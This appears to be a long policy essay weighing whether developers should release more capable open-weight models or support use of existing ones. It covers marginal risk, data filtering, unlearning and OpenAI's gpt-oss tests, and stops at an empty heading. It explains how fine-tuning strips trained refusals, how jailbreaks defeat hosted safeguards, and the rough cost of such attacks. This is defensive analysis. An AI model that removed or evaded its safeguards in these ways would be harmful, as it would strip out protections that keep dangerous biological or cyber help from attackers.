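# Releasing more capable open-weight models or supporting the use of those already released

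## Two courses for developers of open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's flagship GPT models are closed. Their parameters stay on servers that the company or a partner controls, and customers use the models over the internet. Since 2023, Meta in the United States, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China, and many smaller developers have released the parameters of increasingly capable models, and researchers, companies and hobbyists have built on them. A developer cannot take back parameters it has published, and malicious users can do more with a model as its capabilities improve. For each new model, a developer that favours openness can therefore either publish the parameters or withhold them and put its effort into helping people make good use of the models already public.

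### Weights, hosted access and open source

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them, and training adjusts them little by little until the outputs improve. Anyone with the file of weights, some freely available software and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. Producing the weights of a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Altering a finished model is cheap by comparison. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a much smaller set of examples, can improve a model's command of a minority language or its skill at legal drafting. It can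 also remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

Releasing a model means making its weights publicly downloadable. The usual alternative is hosted access, in which people use the model as an online service. Some services offer only an app, while others let customers connect their own software to the model. OpenAI has also let customers fine-tune GPT-5 without giving them the weights. With any form of hosted access, the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model.

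People often call open-weight models "open source", but most of them are not. Brookings uses the term only where the developer also discloses the training code and information about the training data. Stanford HAI says outsiders cannot properly test, reproduce or challenge the work without the data. Licences matter too, since open-source software places few conditions on its users and Meta's licences for its Llama models placed several. Sources still use the term inconsistently. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, said Moonshot's Kimi models may be both open-weight and open source, while the analyst firm RedMonk, in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, said Kimi K2 is not open source, even though its licence borrows open-source branding. For a decision about release, the weights matter most because they carry the model's capabilities.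 Data and code matter mainly to people who want to know how the model acquired those capabilities.

### From GPT-2 to late 2026

Until 2019 AI researchers commonly published their models' weights. In February of that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable news prose, and withheld the full version for fear of spam and other malicious use. It then released the model in four sizes over nine months. Outsiders built a replica in August for about $50,000 of cloud computing, and OpenAI released the largest version in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI never released the weights of the next model, GPT-3.

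Meta revived the practice, partly by accident. In February 2023 it offered the weights of the first Llama model to approved researchers only, but within about a week someone had posted a copy for anyone to download. That July Meta released Llama 2 to the public for research and many commercial uses, and it kept releasing larger versions until April 2025. By then it had a strong rival in DeepSeek, whose R1, released in January 2025, performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss language models, its first with open weights since GPT-2.

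Meta was already moving away from releasing its most capable models openly. It never released Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, and in April 2026 it replaced Llama with Muse Spark, a closed model. In August it promised to release the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model trained on Spark's outputs, but it had not done so when RedMonk reviewed the situation later that summer.

In late 2026 the largest open-weight models come from China. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the state outlet People's Daily Online calls it the world's largest open model in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). American developers mostly keep their flagship models closed and release smaller open-weight ones, as Google does with Gemma and OpenAI with gpt-oss. Anthropic keeps Claude closed. Nvidia and IBM release the weights of their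 Nemotron and Granite models, and Amazon released its first open-weight model around the start of December, according to *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, a UA.News report citing CNBC. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, counted about 20 capable open-model laboratories in both the United States and China in November 2025, but found that many of the American ones released smaller models under more restrictive licences.

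The national pattern has exceptions. Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive licence than K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen model but lets anyone use a much smaller one freely. Of the 96 old and new models that RedMonk was tracking, 51% were open in some way.

### What release gives and what it costs

Bengio and colleagues give the fullest neutral account of both sides. Release lets people who could never afford to train a leading model study one and build on it, which matters most in poorer regions and for languages that large companies neglect. Users can run the model on their own machines and keep sensitive data there. More outsiders can look for flaws, although they may not find them.

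The same freedom also creates risks. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards against harmful use by training the model to refuse some requests and by filtering and monitoring its use. Someone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune the refusals away and leave out the filters. An attacker can also study an open model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual misusers, but a determined one will find a copy elsewhere. The developer also can't fix a flaw in every copy at once, because each user decides whether to install the corrected version.

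Before release, developers can remove dangerous material from the training data. In one line of research, this protected a model against harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful skills. Developers can also give auditors access first, or release the model to progressively larger groups. Bengio and colleagues conclude that if a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of release may outweigh the risks, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. They recommend no policy, and their conclusion does not settle the case that matters here, which is whether to release a model that is more capable than any already public and might be dangerous.

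### The two courses, and where they compete

A developer on the first course releases the weights of each new, more capable model. A developer on the second course withholds the weights of any model more capable than those already public and provides adoption support, meaning money, computing, tools, training and maintenance that help people use released models effectively and safely. It may still train better models and sell hosted access to them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) was an early step in this direction, examining other ways to reach the goals that people pursue through open-sourcing.

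At any given time, a developer must either release a given model or withhold it. In either case, the developer can support the use of models already released. IBM, for example, publishes its Granite models and sells consulting and software to the companies that use them, so each activity helps the other.

How much the two courses compete for money depends on why the developer trains the model. If it trains a model to give it away, the whole training budget could have gone to adoption support, which usually receives much less. For example, OpenAI committed $50 million to AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity, which Bengio and colleagues list among recent investments in society's resilience. That is well below the cost of one leading model. If the developer would train the model anyway to sell hosted access, release adds only the cost of extra testing and documentation,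 plus any revenue lost to people who run the model themselves. The lost revenue can be large. Matt Garman, who heads Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025 that he would not give away something he had spent billions to build.

Developers face a similar trade-off on a smaller scale when they allocate staff and computing power. Engineers preparing the next model are not available to maintain the previous one or help a hospital adapt it, and chips used for a training run cannot serve users at the same time.

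A company can also withhold its best model without spending anything on users of its public ones, but it then becomes a closed developer. RedMonk thinks that delays between announcing a model and publishing its weights once reflected safety reviews and now more likely reflect commercial motives.

### Six premises for the second course

The argument for withholding new weights and supporting the use of old ones rests on six premises.

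1. Release cannot be undone, and safeguards do not hold once the weights are public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the developer then loses the power to revoke access, update protections or prevent misuse, as Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic could ban accounts that had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development; CBS News points out that such oversight is harder when users run a model on their own hardware.

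2. A more capable model adds material risk. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. It may be small, as OpenAI's tests of maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss suggested for that model. Bengio and colleagues warn, however, that a series of releases can raise total risk substantially even if each step looks acceptable.

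3. Withholding a model delays the public's access to its capabilities. This depends on the other developers. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models led the best open ones by less than a year, and Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 that July showed that one company's restraint does not bind the rest.

4. Attackers gain more from the new weights than defenders do. Amodei's example is biology, where he thinks a sufficiently capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while the defence takes years, according to a summary by news.baeke.info (2026). He adds that testing before release should settle such questions, which makes this premise a hypothesis about particular fields and models.

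5. People could get most of the benefits from existing models if someone helped them. Trask (2025) and his co-authors separate the availability of a model from access to it, by which they mean the resources, the technical ease and the usefulness that people need to do anything with it. Publicly available weights are of little use to a clinic with no computers to run them on. This supports the claim that release is not enough. It does not show that a better model would add little for those who are already equipped.

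6. The loss to research, competition and the spread of power is small, or the developer can avoid it by other means. This is the premise that friends of openness have contested longest. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that restrictions in the name of safety could concentrate power in groups stronger than any state.

A rough sum shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that withholding delays public access to a model's capabilities by *D* months. Let *h* be the harm that access would add in each month, after subtracting what defenders gain, and let *b* be the other benefits it would add in each month over existing models that people use well. Let *c* be the lasting cost of withholding to research, competition and the spread of power. Then withholding is worthwhile if

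(*h* − *b*) × *D* > *c*.

Under premises 1, 2 and 4, *h* is large; under premise 5, *b* is small; under premise 3, *D* is long enough to matter; and under premise 6, *c* is low. If another developer will release an equivalent model next week, *D* is close to zero and almost any value of *c* outweighs the gain, however dangerous the model is. The sum treats the monthly amounts as constant. This favours release in one respect, because it leaves out the possibility that defenders use the delay to prepare, which would reduce the harm the weights do once released.

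The case for supporting adoption does not depend on all of these premises. Someone who rejects the second or third, and so sees no point in withholding more capable models, may still think that the next million dollars would do more good helping users than training another model.

### The case for release, and release on conditions

The most prominent case for continued release came in July 2026, after American officials floated a ban on US companies using Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft and others responded with an open letter, which 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed by the end of the week. In the passages Willison (2026) reproduces, the letter argues that closed models can fail or suffer breaches in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It also argues that open weights let many people examine a model and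 develop safeguards for it, and that defenders need models as good as those attackers use. The version Microsoft published adds that open weights strengthen competition and spread the benefits of AI across the economy. Shepard (2026) quotes the signatories' hope for an open ecosystem "that diffuses into every sector", which the second course is also meant to serve, and notes that wider adoption would sell more of Nvidia's chips. Closed developers have their own interests, and critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspect them of seeking rules that would shut out competitors. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers) argues that those who want restrictions should bear the burden of proof, and that restrictions should be a last resort, imposed only on confident evidence. That argument concerns laws, so it has less force against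 a developer's own decision to wait.

Conditional release is a middle course between the two. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, in which more capable models must meet stricter conditions before their weights become public, and the decision depends on demonstrated safety and the context of use. CFG, a European think tank, adds that developers might in future give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Amodei's view is compatible with this. He declined to sign the July letter, but in a post on Anthropic's website he denied ever having sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. DeepSeek has adopted a version of the idea. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company's December 2026 policy requires a committee's approval before it releases the weights of its more capable models. Developers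 who release models conditionally accept the first premise in full and test the second and fourth for each model. They therefore need tests that can predict what strangers will do with a model after modifying it, which Bengio and colleagues describe as difficult to predict.

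## What a developer can no longer control after releasing weights

The table below compares a company's powers over a hosted model with those that remain after release. The UK AI Security Institute points out in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that a developer can still stop offering downloads, which slows the spread, and release a safer replacement so that people abandon the old version sooner. Zhang (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in arguing, in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, that a developer loses all such powers once the weights are public.

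| Power | Hosted model | Released model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter requests and answers | The developer runs the filters | Users can switch the filters off |
| Monitor use | The developer can inspect requests | The developer sees nothing; a company that hosts a copy can watch its own customers |
| Exclude a user | The developer can check who its customers are and close accounts | The user needs no account |
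| Correct the model | One change reaches every customer | Each user decides whether to install the new version |
| Withdraw the model | The service ends | Downloads may stop, but existing copies keep working |

### Recall, safeguards and monitoring

The first premise combines three claims: nobody can recall the copies, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see what users do. These claims rest on different evidence, and one can be true where another is false. If a hospital runs an unmodified model on its own computers, the developer cannot see how it is used, but the safeguards are still in place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have tampered with closed models through the fine-tuning services that their developers sell. In those cases, the company still held the weights and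 could have monitored what the researchers did.

The firmest claim is that a developer cannot recall released weights. When Casper and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They know of no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing the copies they have. How much this matters depends on how much harm the model could do.

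Users of an open-weight model can remove a filter that runs alongside it with no effort, and they can remove refusals trained into the weights with a little effort. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

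Users who run a model themselves gain privacy because the developer can't monitor them, but this also leaves everyone with poorer evidence about how the model is used. A company that can see its customers' requests can check them for misuse. OpenAI had no such records for the copies of GPT-2 that people downloaded, so its 2019 report of no strong evidence of misuse carries less weight than a similar report from a company with those records. The lack of records also makes it hard to measure the good that open models do.

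### A dangerous flaw found a month after launch

Suppose a month after a model's launch, outside researchers find that it gives accurate help with a dangerous laboratory procedure if someone words the request unusually.

If the model is hosted, the developer can block requests that exploit a flaw as soon as it has a working filter. It can also search any records it kept for users who found the flaw earlier, close their accounts, and restore an older version of the model while it trains a corrected one. It cannot take back answers the model has already given. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

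If the developer has released the weights, it can take down the download page, publish a corrected version and warn people. A model as popular as gpt-oss-120b would have been downloaded some three million times in that month. The number of people behind those downloads is unknown, since one user or automated system can download the same model many times. The developer has no records showing whether anyone has exploited the flaw. Attackers can also learn from the warning which old version to look for. A developer that hosts its model can fix the problem first and then publish the details safely.

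A correction achieves less when some users want the flaw. GPT-4o's flattery harmed its own users, and most people running a model with that fault would be glad to replace it. But a few people want help with dangerous procedures, and they will keep the old copy of a model that provides it. The inability to recall released weights therefore matters most when the flaw is a capability that somebody values. Release may also shorten the time it takes to find a flaw, because more outsiders can examine the weights. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's release of R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

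### Why trained refusals give way

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage, when it learns to predict text from trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). Refusal training comes afterwards and uses far fewer examples. It teaches the model when to withhold what it has learned, but leaves the knowledge in the weights. Someone who wants to remove the refusals therefore doesn't need to teach the model biology or chemistry. Refusal training is a small adjustment, and a little further training that rewards compliance is enough to reverse it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from a survey of earlier work that capabilities are extremely hard to remove from a pretrained model.

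Researchers have tried to remove the knowledge itself, using methods called unlearning. Those who develop these methods often report that a model withstands hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same models, the best withstand several hundred steps, each a small update to the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

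Users can disable a released model's safeguards without intending any harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working after they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents might remove a safeguard in the same way without noticing.

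### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If later training cannot reliably remove knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on all the data. For the others, a program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

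The researchers tested the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They discarded questions that other models could answer from the multiple-choice options alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, and no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, far longer than the best defences added after training.

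Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information that someone else supplied. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a scientific abstract containing the answer, it answered well. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers add that an attacker who can find the right text may not need the model much, which is fair for simple facts but less so for work that requires combining many sources.

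Ten thousand steps is also less protection than it sounds. The researchers concede that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a full ten-thousand-step attack takes about $50 of rented computing power, if the attacker already has suitable text. Getting that text may be the real obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and collecting truly hazardous material would take expertise that few attackers have. Nobody has yet measured how good the collection must be for the attack to work.

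In 2026, Rathi and Radford made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the figure was about 1/30. The effect of token filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger than any in these experiments. Filtered models could also still learn to refuse medical questions, although some earlier research on toxic language had suggested that a model must know a subject to decline it properly.

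In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second safeguard to filtering. At regular intervals during pretraining, they trained the model to predict some of the excluded medical documents badly. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to make their largest model, with about a billion parameters, predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as many, but still only roughly a ten-thousandth of what the model saw in pretraining. The figure is not directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested for correct answers to questions, and how strong a safeguard appears depends heavily on the test used.

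Protein models learn from the sequences of proteins instead of from words, and biologists usually release them with open weights. Maiwald and colleagues trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and left out viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good on the rest. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size and might become a real obstacle for much larger models. But most of the relevant sequences are already public, so an attacker would not need to build an expensive collection. The researchers conclude that controlling access to the data or to the models themselves may also be necessary. They measured prediction, and nobody yet knows how gains in prediction translate into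 an ability to cause harm.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that directs most of what a model learns about a dangerous subject, such as virology, into a small separate module that the developer can later remove. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing the module worked nearly as well as filtering the training data. A developer could in principle release the model without the module and let vetted customers use the complete version for legitimate work through a hosted service. However, the researchers tested tampering only mildly, with about half a million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, and they expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the removed knowledge.

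### Why filtering suits biology better than cyber security

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. Much of the biology relevant to weapons fits that description. A model trained without the literature on how particular viruses became more transmissible can still write letters, solve equations and explain photosynthesis. Filtering has worked less well against general tendencies, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests, because a model can learn these from almost any part of its training data.

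Hacking skill is probably hard to remove by filtering training data. Finding a weakness in a program draws on the same understanding of code as writing or repairing it, and a defender has to recognise a flaw in order to fix it. Models can learn this from ordinary code, manuals and bug reports. A filter broad enough to remove the skill would probably make the model a poor programmer, and a narrower one would leave much of the skill in place. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defence. Roland and colleagues included a cyber security module in their experiments, but they trained and tested it on academic papers about the subject. Their results therefore show how well a model predicts such papers, not how well it can break into a computer.

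Biology is the easier case for filtering, but even there, the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make weapons, so a filtered model will be less useful to some virologists. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine in their experiments, the largest model also got worse at biology. On their measure, the loss in biology was about a seventh of the loss in medicine. Filtering can also fail. Casper and colleagues cite one attempt on gpt-oss that did not work, and other work in which filtering niche scientific topics gave no durable protection.

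### Problems still unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, grouped by stage, from choosing training data to tracking models after release.

| Stage | What researchers do not yet know how to do |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing training data | Predict which harms filtering will prevent; filter well across languages, media and model sizes; tell when harmless data will still produce a dangerous capability |
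| Training | Make unlearning survive tampering; plant false beliefs about hazardous procedures without side effects; stop a model from using harmful information it looks up |
| Testing under tampering | Build rigorous shared tests; decide which modifications represent the worst case; find the attacks and defences that matter without trying them all; test thousands of models |
| Releasing in stages | Stop users from reconstructing the part of a model that the developer keeps on its own servers; make such split models fast and cheap enough; make locks based on hardware or encryption practical |
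| Tracking released models | Mark weights so that the mark survives modification; trace which models descend from which; prove affordably how a developer trained a model |

Several of these would help with the loss of monitoring as well as safeguards. A durable mark in the weights would let investigators identify a model they came across, but it would not help them find copies running in private. None of these measures would let a developer recall a fully released model. The split and locked models in the fourth row avoid the problem only because users do not yet have weights they can run freely.

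Developers have reported little use of even the existing safety tools. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, under hostile fine-tuning, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or methods for tracing the model. These counts cover only what developers disclosed, and they may have done more. But outsiders still have little reason to assume that a popular open-weight model has any safeguard that fine-tuning cannot easily remove.

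### Jailbreaks and stolen weights

A defender of release can reply that closed models are not under control either, rightly pointing out that users jailbreak them with prompts that get around the safeguards and that a thief could copy the weights. Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford acknowledge that easily found jailbreaks defeat even the monitoring systems that closed developers put around their models.

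A developer has more control over a jailbroken hosted model than over released weights. Attackers using a jailbreak have to send requests through the developer's own system, so the developer may close their accounts, and the jailbreak may stop working once the developer notices it. Attackers with the weights can practise in private for as long as they like, and their modified copies keep working. They can also train new harmful skills into the model, which a prompt cannot do to the same extent. But if the developer of a hosted model keeps poor records or responds slowly, a good jailbreak may be almost as useful to an attacker as the weights for months.

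Someone who steals a model's weights can do everything a downloader can, and the developer can't recall the stolen copy any more than a released one. But release gives the model to everyone on the first day, including people who could never break into a well-guarded company, while theft gives it first to the thief. The thief may be a foreign intelligence service with good reason to keep it secret, or may post it online, as someone did with the first Llama model. Withholding weights therefore protects better against small groups and lone attackers than against a capable state, and its protection depends on the developer's security. In the sum set out earlier, a public leak ends the delay *D* on the day it happens, so the cost of guarding the weights should be counted as part of the cost of withholding them.

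## What a new release adds to the risk from models already public

The second premise is that a more capable model adds material risk. Losing control of a model matters little if attackers could already do the same things with another one, so testing this premise means comparing the world after a release with the world without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a method for estimating this difference, called the marginal risk. The paper covers only intentional misuse, and it compares open models with closed ones or with older technologies such as web search.

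Marginal risk can be small even when total risk is large. Suppose criminals commit 1,000 serious frauds a year with the help of models already public, and would commit 1,040 after a new release. The marginal risk of the new model is 40 frauds a year, even if the criminals use it for all 1,040, because they would have committed the other 1,000 with the old models. Counting every fraud that involves the new model would overstate its effect by a factor of 26.

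Most tests measure capability, not risk, and the same gain in test scores can mean a large increase in risk or none. Suppose an attack has three independent steps, and an attacker using an existing model has a 50% chance of completing each. A better model that raises each chance to 60% raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds from 12.5% to 21.6%, an increase of 73%. But if the attack also needs equipment that the attacker cannot get, it fails with either model.

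### The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. They applied it to two kinds of misuse. The six steps for fake intimate images of real people went as follows.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the culprits are individuals or online groups who make sexual images of people they know or of public figures.
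2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them using older techniques.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit organisation coordinates takedowns across several of them.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Open image models let people with no editing skill make pictures of a specific person, users can easily get around the guardrails, and several incidents had already harmed real victims.
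5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them from spreading. Platforms can still act against versions that someone has tailored to this purpose.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One is that the abuse may move to small or encrypted platforms that takedowns do not reach.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case, but little in the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for that search, defenders could use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, and there was no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift dramatically as models improved. Models have improved a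 great deal since then. Zhang notes that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public over cyber security concerns, so the low estimate from 2024 is not a reliable guide to the risk from 2026 models.

Kapoor and colleagues used the method to check seven earlier studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six left at least one step incomplete. They stressed that these studies were not necessarily wrong, but did not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk. The missing evidence doesn't show whether the marginal risk is low or high, though supporters of openness sometimes treat it as evidence that the risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and it covers only the kinds of misuse that somebody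 has thought of.

Later evaluations have filled few of these gaps. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, judge that most still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models. Zhang finds that evaluators often skip part of the first step by leaving the assumed attacker vague. A model that adds little for a trained virologist may help a novice a lot, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which one the evaluators assumed. Zhang proposes that evaluators specify the attacker's skills, money, organisation and time before testing, as medical researchers register their plans before a trial.

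### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Developers of other open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would change. To simulate such an attack, they removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and then fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

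They assumed a technically skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. For biology, they trained the model on specialist material and on searching the web. For cyber security, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice puzzles where the player breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

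The researchers compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

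The table combines the study's findings with the experts' scores from OpenAI's model card, the technical document that accompanied the release. A "strong expert" scored at the 80th percentile of the experts tested.

| Biology test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little-known practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About level | Level with Kimi K2 |
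| Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Slightly behind | Level with all three |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below | Behind | Slightly ahead of R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below | Behind | Ahead of all three |

On the first test, Wallace and colleagues report the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3, Zhang reports it 1.2 points behind, and o3 ranks first in the model card. The gap is too small to matter, since some of the tests have error margins of several points.

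SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more automated tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above R1 with web browsing. In a broader assessment that included trying to misuse the models by hand, SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

The fine-tuning achieved much less in cyber security. The fine-tuned model scored three points below o3 on professional-level puzzles it had not seen in training, about the same as before the fine-tuning. The researchers set up five imitation computer networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps together, and no model completed any of them unaided. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on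 a live system would probably attract attention.

The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. These faults have little to do with hacking, and developers work to correct them in every new model because they affect ordinary customers too. A later open-weight model could therefore be much better at hacking without anyone having trained it for that, so the cyber results of 2025 are weak evidence of what such a model could do.

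### How the results led to release

OpenAI's decision depended on two questions. The first was whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the High level. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not raised it to that level in either field. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

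The answer to the second question changed while OpenAI was working on it. According to the model card, the company at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. Then Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI added both to the comparison. On most of the biology tests, some open model now scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI released it.

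The study may have overstated the marginal risk, because OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible with competitors' models that it had not fine-tuned. It may also have understated the risk, because a real attacker might find better data, build better tools around the model, or train it on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The tests were also mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Judged against the six steps, the study is strong on the assumed attacker, the comparison with other models and the statement of uncertainties. It barely covers existing defences or how easily society could improve them, because OpenAI treated test scores as the only influence on marginal risk.

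The finding that gpt-oss was below High is also hard for outsiders to check. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had never published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance but did not share them.

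The missing criteria matter because the result was close in some respects. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. The exception was the test on errors in published laboratory procedures, so a judgement that o3 and gpt-oss were below High depended heavily on that test. One reviewer suggested dropping this test from the thresholds because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying no other test gave the same signal, and added the test on unpublished procedures, where the models also fell short of expert level.

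CFG's broader criticism is that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with "a moving target", under its own rules and without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, so outsiders could not examine their reasoning as they could at least examine OpenAI's.

The study is weak evidence against the second premise, because gpt-oss was about as capable as the best open models of its day and so would be expected to add little. The premise concerns models that are clearly more capable than anything already public, and the same tests might show that such a model adds much more. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

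### How small additions accumulate

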